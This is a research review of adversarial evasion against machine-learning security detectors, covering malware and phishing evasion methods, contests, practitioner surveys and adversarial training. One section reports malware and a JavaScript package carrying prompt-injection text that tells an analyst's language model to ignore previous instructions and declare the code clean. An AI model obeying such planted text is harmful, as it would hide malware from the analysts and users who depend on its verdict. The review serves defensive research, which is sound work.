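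The closest successor is the Robust Android Malware Detection competition, which supplied the newer collection of apps in Scano and colleagues' experiments. Entrants submit detectors instead of attacks, and the organisers test the detectors against altered apps and malware from later years. Unlike the older contests, this measures whether a detector keeps working over time. But the competition has no open challenge for outside attackers, who might think of attacks the organisers haven't. Large public collections such as Košťál and Jureček's have a similar weakness, because their files aren't adapted to the detector being tested.

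### How long a result lasts

Cylance's customers began to receive a fix within days of the disclosure, so the published success rates soon described an old version of the product. Results from scanning services can change without an announcement. *Towards Accurate Labeling of Android Apps for Reliable Malware Detection* (2020) followed ten malicious apps on VirusTotal for six weeks in 2019, and only three kept the same number of detections. Some of the changes occurred because VirusTotal had removed engines that correctly flagged two of the apps, not because detection had improved or worsened.

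This makes it risky to compare an old report on the original file with a new report on the altered one. Vendors may have had years to add signatures for the original but have never seen the altered file, so some of the apparent evasion could disappear once they have had time to examine it. Joyce and colleagues allowed for such delays in building their dataset by checking each file within 24 hours of its first appearance on VirusTotal and again at least 90 days later.

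Other evidence suggests that products change more slowly. Yang and colleagues followed their 11 products for seven months, and the agreement between their imitation models and the products fell by only 1.6%. This suggests that an attacker wouldn't have to start again after each update, but it doesn't prove that every altered file continued to evade detection, because the figure measures only how well the models still predicted the products' verdicts.

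These findings are consistent if an altered file stops working sooner than the method that produced it. A vendor can add a signature for one file in hours, but removing the weakness it exploits may require new features and a retrained model. In 2019, one of the Skylight researchers similarly predicted that Cylance could quickly block the published text but would find the underlying bias much harder to remove.

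Repeated testing could measure the two separately. Daily scans are practical: Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Benchmarking Label Dynamics of VirusTotal Engines*, collected VirusTotal's verdicts on more than 14,000 files every day for a year. But rescanning the same files mostly shows how vendors respond to files they already have. A researcher would also need altered files that no vendor has seen. They could prepare 1,200 at the start, upload 100 new ones each month and rescan the earlier ones. The results for one engine might then look like this:

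| Files uploaded earlier | Files uploaded for the first time | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Detected | Detected | The vendor has countered the method |
| Detected | Missed | The vendor recognises only the files it has seen |
| Missed | Missed | The vendor hasn't responded, or its response doesn't work |

Each month's batch would need re-signed copies of the originals, or an equivalent for other file types, to show how much of the evasion comes from the new hash. It would also need harmless programs, to check whether the engine had started to flag more files of every kind. The researcher would need to compare the same engines every month, so that a change in VirusTotal's list of engines wasn't mistaken for a change in detection.

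## What real attackers and practitioners are seen to do

The attackers in the experiments so far were researchers, who have a reason to prefer new methods, whereas someone who wants to steal passwords will use whatever works. *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022) argues that criminals mostly get past machine-learning systems by guessing and using simple tricks, and that companies therefore give adversarial examples a low priority. Its six authors came from universities and from companies including Meta and Norton, and presented it at a conference in February 2023.

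### Why a criminal might not bother

They argue in part that an attacker often can't see the model. They call a system "invisible" if the people whose activity it classifies may not learn whether it acted, when, or why. Their main example is Facebook's spam detection. Its first layers are meant to stop large-scale attacks, including attempts to learn from large numbers of queries. Deep learning is used mostly in the last layer, which few events reach. The system's response combines several layers and may come late. A spammer whose post disappears can't tell which layer removed it, so the response is of little use for estimating a gradient.

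Researchers usually measure an attacker's effort by counting queries, but Apruzzese and colleagues looked at how teams spent their time in the 2021 phishing contest described earlier. The winning team used 320 queries and was the last to submit, while the third-place team used 608 and was the first. Both relied only on their knowledge of phishing pages and detectors. The winners used fewer queries but apparently spent more time, and both matter to a criminal.

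In a 2022 discussion that Apruzzese and colleagues quote, Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security company Sophos, said that building a tool that produces many different attacks with no obvious common mark takes more resources than computing an adversarial example. The attacks need to differ because a defender can block a whole batch that shares a mark. He also questioned giving adversarial examples priority ("why prioritize this one?"), since plenty of common attacks already got past detection.

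### Nine thousand uncertain phishing pages

Apruzzese and colleagues first searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about harm from AI systems, and found no incident that stemmed from an adversarial example. They then asked a security company for data from its phishing detector, which uses deep learning to check whether a page looks like a known brand's website.

*Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?* (Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues, 2023) describes a detector of this kind. Three of the researchers had also worked on the earlier paper. The detector labels a page at an unfamiliar address as phishing if it closely resembles a brand's site and as benign if the resemblance is weak. Pages in between go into a queue for human analysts.

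In July 2022, the detector in the original case study was uncertain about roughly 9,000 phishing pages. The vast majority were unlike anything in its training data. The researchers examined a small subset of the rest, which gave them 100 pages that seemed to use some form of evasion. PromptRiskDB's *Attempted Evasion of ML Phishing Webpage Detection System*, a copy of the case's entry in a public catalogue of attacks on AI, lists the methods:

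| Method | Count |
|---|---|
| Company name in a different style | 25 |
| Blurry logo | 23 |
| Cropping | 20 |
| No company name | 16 |
| No logo | 13 |
| Different logo | 12 |
| Five other methods, such as a stretched logo or a patterned background | 38 |

The counts add up to 147, so some pages used more than one method. None of these methods requires a gradient, and a person could apply any of them in an ordinary image editor. The website of *Real Attackers Don’t Compute Gradients* has screenshots of all 100 pages, so other researchers can check the classification.

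The sample is a poor place to look for optimised attacks. It contains only the 9,000 pages the detector was uncertain about. A phisher who had computed the best possible change would aim for a very low resemblance score, and the detector would then label the page benign without sending it to the queue. The case study is good evidence that crude edits can make a commercial model uncertain, but much weaker evidence that nobody uses better ones. The researchers' answer to whether real attackers compute gradients was "We cannot prove it (yet)".

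Intent is also hard to infer from a screenshot. A logo may be blurry because the phisher wanted to confuse a detector, or because they copied a small image and enlarged it.

The July pages also did not necessarily get past the whole product. According to PromptRiskDB, other components of the system identified them as phishing, so they evaded at most one model. Draganovic and colleagues report that users did see a different set of uncertain pages, from late 2022, which means those pages also got through the other layers.

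People often noticed that something was wrong with such pages. Yuan and colleagues used 28 of the 100 pages in the study of 470 participants described earlier, and participants spotted them more easily than ordinary phishing pages. The comparison isn't exact, because different participants saw each kind of page and the evasive ones imitated only eight of the 15 brands. Draganovic and colleagues tested pages on 126 people without telling them that the study was about phishing. Most recognised the badly made pages, but some of the better ones deceived most people, including IT experts. Most of the pages the company supplied were badly made, but that may not matter much to a phisher, who can put up many pages and needs only a few to work.

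### What later evidence adds

elShehaby and Matrawy repeated in May 2026 that there was no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade an intrusion detector. They cite earlier work by Apruzzese for this and report no new search, so the statement shows only that they knew of no counterexample.

Nasr and colleagues question how much the absence of gradients matters. An attacker could make random changes to a file, keep the one that lowers the score most, and repeat. This usually takes more attempts than using gradients, which show which bytes are worth changing, but it can produce the same kind of file. An analyst who later found five altered bytes in a PDF could not reliably tell whether the attacker had calculated them or found them by trial and error.

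The best later evidence about phishing comes from messages that got past every automated filter. In *A Closer Look At Modern Evasive Phishing Emails*, Boulila, Dacier and colleagues studied five companies that together receive more than 60 million emails a month. Commercial security products removed 17% of these. Each month, employees reported about 14,000 of the delivered messages as suspicious, and experts confirmed about 500 of those as malicious. Between January and October 2024, the experts confirmed 5,181 malicious emails in total.

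About half of them contained no link or other web content at all. These were mostly plain fraud, such as a false claim that the company owed a supplier money. Another 1,551 led to a working phishing page. The researchers looked for evasion methods in the emails and pages:

| Method | Emails | What it interferes with |
|---|---|---|
| Cloudflare Turnstile, a free service that blocks automated visitors | 943 | The program that fetches the page for scanning |
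| Long random text after the message | At least 270 | A filter that reads the message |
| Slightly shifted colours across the whole page | 103 | A detector that compares appearance |
| A one-time password before the page opens | 47 | The program that fetches the page |
| A malformed QR code that phones can still read | 35 | The program that extracts links |

The random text and the shifted colours could change a model's output, and both take little effort, which fits the argument of Apruzzese and colleagues. But Turnstile, which was about nine times as common as the colour shift, keeps the scanner from reaching the page, so even a perfect model would have nothing to classify. The QR code exploits a similar gap between what the security product reads and what the victim's phone reads. Boulila and colleagues tested three leading email products in April 2024, and two missed the link. The vendors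 have since fixed this.

These attackers were still careful. The median phishing domain was about 24 days old when the email arrived, apparently because filters flag new domains as suspicious. Almost three-quarters of the working phishing pages imitated the recipient company's own login page. This supports the claim that criminals avoid demanding mathematics, but they do seem to consider how detection works, and to study the system around the model more closely than the model itself.

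The figures don't measure how well any method works. Turnstile appeared in 74% of the emails that led to fake login pages. If it also appeared in 74% of the emails that the filters blocked, it gave the attackers no advantage. Boulila and colleagues had no access to the filters' inner workings and say they can't determine which method caused an evasion. Their sample also excludes any email that got past the filters and deceived the employee who read it.

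### Malware that addresses the analyst's AI

Some analysts now use language models to explain suspicious code, which gives malware writers a new model to attack. In June 2025, researchers at the Israeli security company Check Point reported a Windows program containing text that instructed such a model to ignore its previous instructions and reply that it had detected no malware. The attack failed on the two OpenAI models they tested. The program looked unfinished, so it may have been an experiment rather than part of a real campaign.

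Koi Security, which checks software packages for malicious code, reported a similar attempt in December 2025. A malicious package for JavaScript developers contained a sentence instructing its reader to forget everything it knew and claiming that the code was legitimate. Koi still identified the package as malicious, and finding the sentence there doesn't show that it worked on any other scanner.

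The purpose of such text is clear, unlike that of a blurry logo, but its effectiveness is harder to establish. Check Point's result applies to two models from 2025, with the instructions its researchers gave them. A product that uses another model, or lets the model close a case without human review, might respond differently. A successful attempt would also be less likely to be reported, because the analyst would have received a reassuring answer and moved on.

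These cases differ from attacks in which criminals use AI to work faster. A phisher who asks a language model to write a convincing email has not attacked a detector, even if the email gets through. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre has said that the AI-assisted attacks it had seen were faster and cheaper but not novel. That is not evidence that adversarial examples are becoming more common, and a count of "AI attacks" that mixes the two kinds is a poor measure of how often anyone targets a detection model. AI could still affect that number indirectly by making it cheaper to build software such as the tool Berlin described.

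### What practitioners say they have met

Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues (2022), in *Machine Learning Security in Industry*, surveyed 139 people who work with machine learning. Twenty-four of them said that someone or something had circumvented one of their AI systems. When the researchers read the descriptions, only five concerned attacks on machine learning:

| What the 24 described | Replies |
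|---|---|
| Evasion | 3 |
| Poisoning, or tampering with training data | 2 |
| Data breaches | 6 |
| Ordinary attacks, such as theft of computing power | 4 |
| Too vague to classify | 9 |

Even the three cases of evasion are doubtful. Two involved recognition errors in self-driving vehicles, and the participants doubted that anyone had caused the errors on purpose. The third involved job seekers who sent spam to improve their chances. None concerned malware, intrusions or phishing.

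In answer to a different question, one participant said that users of their service had tried out comments to see which ones triggered the spam and abuse models, then shared what they learned. This black-box attack, carried out by hand, is closer to the subject of this report but isn't among the five.

The survey can't show that attacks on security detectors are rare, because only 15 of the 139 participants worked in IT security. Even if none of the 15 had encountered such an attack, the share among similar workers could be as high as 18%, at 95% confidence. The 15 considered evasion significantly more relevant than the other participants did.

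Participants' reasons for dismissing evasion also fit other industries better than security. The most common reason, which 11 gave, was that an attacker couldn't access the model's inputs. Ten said the attack wasn't relevant to their use of AI, and seven doubted that anyone would have a motive. These reasons are reasonable for a hospital that analyses its own scans, but they don't apply to malware scanning, where the attacker supplies the file and has an obvious reason to disguise it.

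Kumar and colleagues interviewed 28 organisations for *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020) and found that their security engineers mostly could not detect or respond to attacks on machine-learning systems. All 28 said AI security was important to their business, but only six were ready to assign staff to it. Some expected their cloud provider to supply robust models, and many security analysts assumed that popular machine-learning software was already secure against manipulation.

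For *Security is not my field, I’m a stats guy* (2023), Mink, Kaur and colleagues interviewed 21 data scientists and engineers about why defences were missing. Lack of knowledge was one reason, but participants also found it hard to judge how much risk their own models faced, and their employers rewarded other goals. A data scientist in that position may leave out a defence without having decided that the threat is small.

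So a low priority can reflect an informed judgement, as at Sophos, or the lack of one. *Expanding ML-Documentation Standards For Better Security* (2025) cites interviews from 2021 by Boenisch and colleagues, in which almost two-thirds of practitioners rated security as important, yet 24% had not heard of any common attack on machine learning. It also notes that practitioners worry most about poisoning and stolen models, while most attack research is about evasion. In their later study of threat models, Grosse and colleagues questioned 271 practitioners and again found a mismatch between the attackers that researchers imagine and the conditions in which companies use AI.

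### A study with full access

Surveys record what people remember and are willing to tell. *Security and Machine Learning in the Real World* (Evtimov, Cui and colleagues, 2020) instead describes how a team mostly from Microsoft Research attacked their own organisation's machine-learning systems, which served millions of users. The team had full access to these systems and found that the weaknesses often lay in the ordinary program code that combined the outputs of several models.

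A system may use one model to reject invalid inputs and a second to analyse the rest. If the first model lets an invalid input through, the second has to judge something it was never trained on, and the code that follows may behave unpredictably. Making each model more accurate doesn't fix this, and testing either model in isolation wouldn't reveal it.

Evtimov and colleagues also found that attackers seldom succeeded on their first attempt, even when they knew every component of the system and all the model's parameters. They therefore recommend that a system stop answering after it receives several suspicious inputs. This limit would help least against an attacker who can test inputs privately, as researchers could with the public copy of Gmail's file-type model.

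Repairing a model could be slow because some programs relied on stored results from the old version, so engineers had to run both versions side by side until they had collected enough new data. Evtimov and colleagues say that exploitable weaknesses often persisted for a long time as a result. They suggest leaving the model unchanged and placing separate checks in front of it, because engineers can update those faster.

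They agree with Apruzzese and colleagues that unsophisticated attacks are more likely than the small, carefully computed changes studied in most research, but add that the simple attacks are just as hard to defend against. Their evidence is hard to weigh because they don't name the product or say how many attacks they tried, so we can't tell how rare "seldom" is. Most of their examples involve images and video rather than malware or network traffic, and the attackers were again researchers.

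### Why successful evasion is hard to see

A file that a detector labels benign normally gets no further attention. Security companies could check a random sample of these files for missed attacks, but this would take a lot of analysts' time. If one in 10,000 files labelled benign were a disguised attack, analysts would have to check about 30,000 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one. That would take 500 hours at one minute per file, and a minute is rarely enough to recognise well-disguised malware.

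Companies that find such attacks may not publish them. Draganovic and colleagues received their pages under a non-disclosure agreement and refer to the company by an invented name. For legal reasons, Boulila and colleagues could not name the email products that missed the QR codes. A vendor has little to gain from announcing that its model failed, and may fear helping other attackers. The public record therefore depends heavily on outside discoveries such as the Cylance bypass, which was found by researchers who had reasons to publish that a criminal would not have had.

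### Does rarity mean low risk?

*Adversarial Machine Learning for Social Good* (Al-Maliki, Qayyum and colleagues, 2023) states that adversarial examples have not seriously threatened complex real systems, and that if the attacks are less effective outside the laboratory, "these attacks might not matter". It uses this to argue that researchers should put the techniques to socially useful purposes, such as protecting photographs from manipulation.

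The sceptics have a good case when a company is deciding how to spend next year's security budget. Most of the observed evasion uses simple methods, and a defence against optimised changes wouldn't stop a phishing page that the scanner can't open. But criminals may avoid adversarial examples because simpler methods still work. If so, the rarity of these attacks is weak evidence of how well a detector would resist them.

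An example with invented prices shows how the choice could change. Suppose a simple disguise costs $10 per attempt and works 5% of the time, so each success costs $200 on average. A tool that optimises the disguise costs $6,000 to build. Each attempt with it also costs $10 but works 20% of the time, so each success costs an average of $50 on top of the building cost.

| Situation | Cost per success with the simple disguise | Cost of building the tool | Successes needed before the tool pays for itself |
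|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | $200 | $6,000 | 40 |
| Filters improve, and the simple disguise works only 1% of the time | $1,000 | $6,000 | 7 |
| The tool becomes ten times cheaper to build | $200 | $600 | 4 |

Before either change, an attacker who expects 20 successes before the vendor responds has no reason to build the tool, but either change is enough to give that attacker a reason. This could happen without any earlier adversarial attack as a warning, because the calculation depends only on prices and success rates.

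The second row is awkward for defenders because better protection against simple tricks makes the optimised attack worthwhile. AI assistance matters in the third row. If it makes software cheaper to write, it reduces the cost that Berlin considered the main obstacle, even when the criminals who use it have so far attempted nothing new. But a vendor that updates its detector quickly gives attackers less time to earn back the cost of the tool, and AI assistance may also help the vendor update quickly.

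## What literature reviews show about the missing stages

Whether an optimised attack would be worthwhile for a criminal depends on how often it succeeds from start to finish, which hardly any study measures. Literature reviews help show where most studies stop, because reviewers ask the same questions of every paper, though they can count only what they ask about. The three reviews with the most detailed tables all cover evasion. Each has some measure of whether the altered input could exist or work, but none has a column for whether it gets past other layers of defence or does damage in the target's environment.

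### How many attacks go beyond a feature vector

Pierazzi and colleagues reported in 2019 that more than 1,600 papers on adversarial machine learning had appeared in the previous six years. They said roughly 40 of these (about 2.5%) were about malware, and that many of those worked only in feature space.

The 2021 survey by Rosenberg and colleagues lists attacks in seven tables and records whether each one is "end-to-end". In their sense, this means only that the attack produces a functional sample. The rows add up as follows:

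| What the attacked model does | Rows | Marked end-to-end |
|---|---|---|
| Detects malware | 17 | 10 |
| Detects malicious web addresses | 5 | 4 |
| Filters spam | 7 | 5 |
| Recognises faces, voices or irises | 8 | 6 |
| Detects network intrusions | 9 | 1 |
| Monitors or controls machinery | 7 | 0 |
| Total | 53 | 26 |

Some rows combine several papers, and five rows concern only tampering with training data. Without those five, the total is 23 of 48. The survey's table lists one Android attack as producing a feature vector, but its text describes the same attack as producing a valid app. Counting that attack would raise the malware figure to 11.

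The format of the input explains much of the difference between applications. If an attacker changes the words of an email, the result is still an email. A web address is also text, although an unregistered address doesn't lead to a website. Most of the traffic attacks instead change statistics that summarise many packets, and the researchers don't show how to produce packets with those statistics.

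Rosenberg and colleagues say that fewer than 10% of attacks on traffic and machinery are end-to-end. That is true of the two groups together (1 of 16), but for traffic alone the share is 11%. The one attack that counts as end-to-end is a traffic attack from 2019. Its developers produced a file of altered packets but did not run the traffic to check that the attack still worked.

The survey predicted that security research would follow image research, where attacks on physical objects came several years after attacks on pixel values. Packet experiments by Jin and Apostolaki and by Liu and colleagues show that this has begun to happen with network traffic, but these examples are too few to establish how much the overall share has changed.

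Another column in the survey reflects which results get published as much as how well the attacks work. It marks an attack as effective if its success rate is above 90%, and 52 of the 53 rows get that mark. The exception is an attack on Windows malware detectors that succeeded less than 25% of the time. Its developers also tested their files on commercial engines. One of the 52 attacks marked effective only made malware look like a different family of malware. According to the survey's own text, the attack's developers never showed that a detector would classify the result as benign.

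Only 13 rows pass all five of the survey's tests, which also cover whether the attacker's knowledge, the data and the detector's features are realistic. Four of the 13 are malware attacks, and three of those are Rosenberg's own. The marks may be deserved, since these attacks did produce programs, but another reviewer might have judged some rows differently. The fourth attack targets a raw-byte model. The survey marks its features as realistic, even though the survey's text says real products rarely use such models.

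### Fifty-three studies of tables

Dyrmishi, Djilani and colleagues (2025), in *Insights on Adversarial Attacks for Tabular Machine Learning*, reviewed attacks on models that take a table of features as input. They also ended up with 53 studies, by coincidence. Nineteen of these concern cyber security, and the rest cover general methods, finance and other uses. The reviewers recorded which practical questions each study had taken into account in its design or experiments:

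| Question | Studies, out of 53 |
|---|---|
| Does the altered row fool the model? | 53 |
| Could the altered row exist? | 44 |
| Does the attack work against a defended model? | 19 |
| Does it work against a different model? | 15 |
| Would the row look genuine to an expert? | 11 |
| Does the row keep its meaning, so that an attack is still an attack? | 6 |

Only 13 of the 44 studies covered all three kinds of rule that the reviewers say a possible row must obey. The first kind limits which features can change. In network traffic, for example, the sender can't rewrite the target's replies. Thirty-three studies had such a rule. The second kind concerns structure, such as a packet count that must be a whole number, and 38 studies enforced it. The third concerns relationships between features, such as a byte rate that must equal bytes divided by duration, and 28 studies took these into account.

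Some of the 28 relied on a generative model to learn the relationships from data instead of writing them down, but in one test the review cites, up to 99% of the rows that such models generated broke a rule.

Four of the six studies that considered meaning were about cyber security. One of the four only argued that a small change to the features is likely to preserve the attack, an assumption borrowed from research on images. The review names only one study that measured an attack's success by its real-world effect. That study attacked a credit-scoring model and counted the money the bank lost.

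The review can't show how often researchers build real objects, because it excluded attacks that operate before the detector extracts its features, which rules out most problem-space attacks. Its main search also required the phrase "tabular data", so traffic studies without it could enter only through other routes, such as citations. The figure of 13 in 53 therefore measures how carefully researchers edit feature vectors, and even a row that obeys all three kinds of rule still has to be turned into packets.

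### Reviews of altered programs

Malware researchers more often produce a file, but reviewers struggle to check whether it works. Scano and colleagues compared ten Android attacks from 2017 to 2023. They judged that six could not reliably produce an app that builds, and they couldn't verify the other four, none of which had public code. Five of the ten teams had released their attack, but to repeat any functionality test, a reviewer would have had to write a new one.

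Scano and colleagues give their own attack the best ratings, as the reviewers did in the 2021 survey. They also rate the share of working apps as high for all four attacks they couldn't verify, apparently because those attacks make small edits. This is a reasonable guess, but weaker evidence than their retests of three of the other attacks.

For Windows and other executable files, *Adversarial Binaries* (2025) found no consensus on the best way to edit a program or to search for edits. Studies use different malware, attack different detectors and check function in different ways, so their success rates are difficult to compare directly. The review defines an adversarial binary as a file altered "without loss of function". By that definition, a file that no longer runs doesn't count, so researchers who never ran their files can't know how many adversarial binaries they produced.

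### Fourteen studies and four stages

The reviews don't cover passage and effect, so the only way to see how far individual studies went is to compare them directly. In the table below, "partly" means the researchers covered only part of the stage or used a weaker check than it requires. Evasion counts as tested even if the researchers altered only feature vectors.

| Study | Evasion | Function | Passage | Effect |
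|---|---|---|---|---|
| elShehaby and Matrawy (retraining) | Tested | Not tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| Jin and Apostolaki | Tested | Partly | Not tested | Not tested |
| Liu and colleagues | Tested | Partly | Not tested | Not tested |
| Mukherjee and colleagues | Tested | Partly | Not tested | Not tested |
| Pierazzi and colleagues | Tested | Partly | Not tested | Not tested |
| *Tarallo* | Tested | Tested | Not tested | Not tested |
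| Malware evasion contests | Tested | Tested | Not tested | Not tested |
| *PhantomCall* | Tested | Tested | Partly | Not tested |
| Scano and colleagues | Tested | Tested | Partly | Not tested |
| Košťál and Jureček | Tested | Not tested | Partly | Not tested |
| Ponte and colleagues (pipelines) | Tested | Partly | Tested | Not tested |
| Nasr and colleagues | Tested | Partly | Tested, one file | Partly |
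| Draganovic and colleagues | Partly | Not tested | Tested | Partly |
| Boulila and colleagues | Not tested | Tested | Tested | Not tested |

These fourteen papers go further than a typical paper on the subject, but none fully tested the last stage. The Gmail study came closest to covering all four stages, though it used only one PDF. That PDF opened in the recipient's viewer, but the study did not show that it did any harm there.

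The gaps in the last two rows are on the opposite side from those in the other rows. The studies by Draganovic et al. and Boulila et al. started with phishing that had already reached people, so the researchers knew it had got past the filters. They couldn't establish which change, if any, had fooled which model. In laboratory studies, researchers know exactly what the attacker changed but seldom what would have happened next. Combining the two kinds of evidence would require following the same altered inputs through every stage of the attack.

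### Who described the problem first

Rosenberg and colleagues call their survey the first to discuss the unique challenges of end-to-end attacks in cyber security, map them in a unified taxonomy and use it to suggest future research, but it was not the first to discuss the challenges together. Pierazzi and colleagues had set out four constraints on real attacks in November 2019 and applied them to Android malware, PDFs, JavaScript and several other kinds of input. They credit six earlier works with identifying the difficulty of turning a feature vector back into a real object, and claim only to be the first to identify the four constraints as a set.

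The claim is easier to defend if it refers to the whole combination. The survey covers more applications, sorts attacks by seven characteristics and proposes research based on the gaps in that scheme. It also raises difficulties that the four constraints don't list separately, such as files of very different lengths. Neither work examines how an input gets through a product with several layers and then takes effect, although the constraints on plausibility and routine clean-up touch on how it gets through.

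### Why researchers stop early

Engineering effort is the best-documented reason. *On The Empirical Effectiveness of Unrealistic Adversarial Hardening Against Realistic Adversarial Attacks* (Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and colleagues, 2022) reports how long attacks take to produce one example. A standard gradient attack on a malware detector's features took 0.002 seconds, while AIMED, which edits the actual Windows file, took 45.3 seconds. Producing 10,000 examples would take 20 seconds with the gradient attack and more than five days with AIMED.

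Editing real files takes labour and equipment as well as computing time. Standard software libraries include ready-made gradient attacks, but researchers have to design the edits for each kind of file and test them repeatedly. Those who alter live malware also need an isolated machine, because a mistake could infect their own.

Published work also documents the need for separate expertise. Dyrmishi and colleagues note that general-purpose attacks that keep rows valid, such as MoEvA2, typically need a specialist to write down the rules. *EMBERs in the Dark* (Koch, 2024), a dissertation on altering Windows programs, explains that a file may contain bytes whose purpose becomes clear only when a person takes the program apart by hand, a skill a machine-learning researcher may not have. A plausible inference is that the later stages suffer even more, because they call for people who understand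 mail gateways, office networks and how employees behave.

Direct evidence shows that withheld code makes attacks harder to check. Besides the Android comparison, the 2025 review by Dyrmishi and colleagues found public code for 21 of 61 attacks. Its tables list 25 attacks aimed at cyber security, only seven of which have public code. Without the code, a second team has to rebuild the first stage before it can test the next. Some teams have a good reason to withhold their code, since a working evasion tool would help criminals.

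Dyrmishi and colleagues also suspect that journals and conferences reward evasion above everything else. All 53 studies measured it, and the reviewers call success at evasion the "de facto standard for publication". Their explanation is a hypothesis, because they didn't interview editors or compare accepted papers with rejected ones. In the earlier survey, 52 of 53 attacks were effective, which fits this explanation but also a simpler one, that undefended models are easy to fool.

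Closed products, permission and legal risk are mostly inferred causes of the missing stages. Individual cases show that each can be an obstacle. The researchers who bypassed Cylance's antivirus found a competitor's product harder to obtain, the Gmail study needed Google's agreement, and Boulila and colleagues couldn't name the products they tested for legal reasons. But all these studies went ahead, so they don't show that such obstacles stop research. That would take evidence from people who gave up, for instance a survey asking the developers of feature-space attacks why they went no further.

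### The case for partial studies

A study that stops at the feature vector can still be useful. An evasive file must have an evasive feature vector, so a thorough feature-space attack that fails can rule out real attacks, while one that succeeds does not establish whether a real attack is possible. But if journals favour attacks that work, researchers are less likely to publish the failed attacks, which are more informative.

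The second defence is that a cautious defender wants to test against the worst case. An attacker who can set every feature is at least as strong as one who has to build a file, so a detector that withstands the first should withstand the second. That argument works for a single detector that passes the test, but less well for choosing between two that fail. Suppose 90% of altered vectors evade detector A and 60% evade detector B, so B looks safer. If an attacker can build files for only a tenth of the vectors that evade A but for half of those that evade B, the real evasion rates are 9% for A and 30% for B, and A is the better choice.

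Some researchers object to the missing requirements themselves. The 2025 review describes an argument by Kireev and colleagues that an altered row needn't keep its original meaning, as long as the change is possible and the attacker gets what they want. This makes sense for a loan, because an applicant who actually changes one of their circumstances to get a better score still gets the loan. Malware is different, because a program that no longer steals anything is useless to the attacker. Others say plausibility matters only for the finished object. A strange-looking feature vector may belong to an ordinary web page, and nobody inspects the vector.

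Partial studies also give less help to criminals. A paper that fools a model with feature vectors no real input could produce can expose a weakness without giving anyone a working attack. But a vendor may then dismiss the weakness as theoretical, and nobody can show otherwise without building the attack.

### Does training on unrealistic examples help?

If training on unrealistic examples made a detector resist realistic attacks, defenders could use those examples, which are easier to produce, and the missing stages would matter less to them. Dyrmishi and colleagues tested this in a 2022 study of three tasks and seven datasets. For each task, they trained a model on examples from an unrealistic attack, attacked it with a realistic one, and measured how many of the realistic examples it classified correctly. They compared the result with that of a model trained on the same number of realistic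 examples.

| Task | Unrealistic attack | Realistic attack | Time for 10,000 examples | Did unrealistic training help? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text classification | Misspells words | Replaces words with synonyms | 25 minutes or 1.9 hours | To a limited extent |
| Botnet detection | Changes features freely | Changes features within traffic rules | 20 minutes or 2.6 hours | Yes |
| Malware detection | Changes features freely | Edits the Windows file | 20 seconds or 5.2 days | No |

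The difference in the effort needed to generate examples was largest for malware, where the easier examples could not replace the harder ones. Generating more of the easier examples didn't fix the problem for malware or text.

To explain the results, the researchers compared how each attack moved an input through feature space. They looked at direction, meaning which features changed and in what proportion, and at a measure they call aggressiveness:

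aggressiveness = distance the attack moved the input ÷ distance from the original input to the nearest genuine example of the target class.

An attack's aggressiveness is the distance it moves a piece of malware divided by the distance from that malware to the nearest harmless program. If the nearest harmless program is 10 units away, an attack that moves the malware 12 units has an aggressiveness of 1.2. In the botnet task, and partly in the text task, the unrealistic attacks moved inputs in similar directions to the realistic ones and about as far. In the malware task, they moved inputs in different directions and much less far. Training a model to withstand small changes in one direction does little to prepare it for large changes in another. Real edits to a file probably cause large changes because they have side effects, such as increasing the file's size and altering its entropy.

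The botnet result supports partial studies less than it appears to, because the "realistic" attack there obeyed the rules of traffic but changed only features and sent no packets. The clearest success therefore came from a test in which both attacks stayed in feature space. In the two tasks where the realistic attack produced a real object (a sentence or a program), training on unrealistic attacks helped a little or not at all. With only three tasks, this could be chance, but it is what we would expect if side effects are the problem.

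Later work on traffic supports that reading. Jin and Apostolaki found that training a classifier on packets that could really occur protected it better than training on vectors that hadn't been checked for this. Their classifiers identify apps and VPN connections, not botnets, so the two results don't contradict each other outright. Training on realistic examples can still leave detectors vulnerable. *PhantomCall* reports that after three malware detectors were trained on real altered programs, the same attack still evaded two of them more than 80% of the time.

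The comparison of directions and distances suggests a faster way to decide whether to train on unrealistic examples. A defender could generate 200 realistic malware examples, which would take about two and a half hours at AIMED's speed, and check whether the unrealistic ones move in the same direction and as far. If they do, training on the unrealistic ones is worth trying. The defender should keep some of the realistic examples out of the training data, because only those can show whether the training worked.
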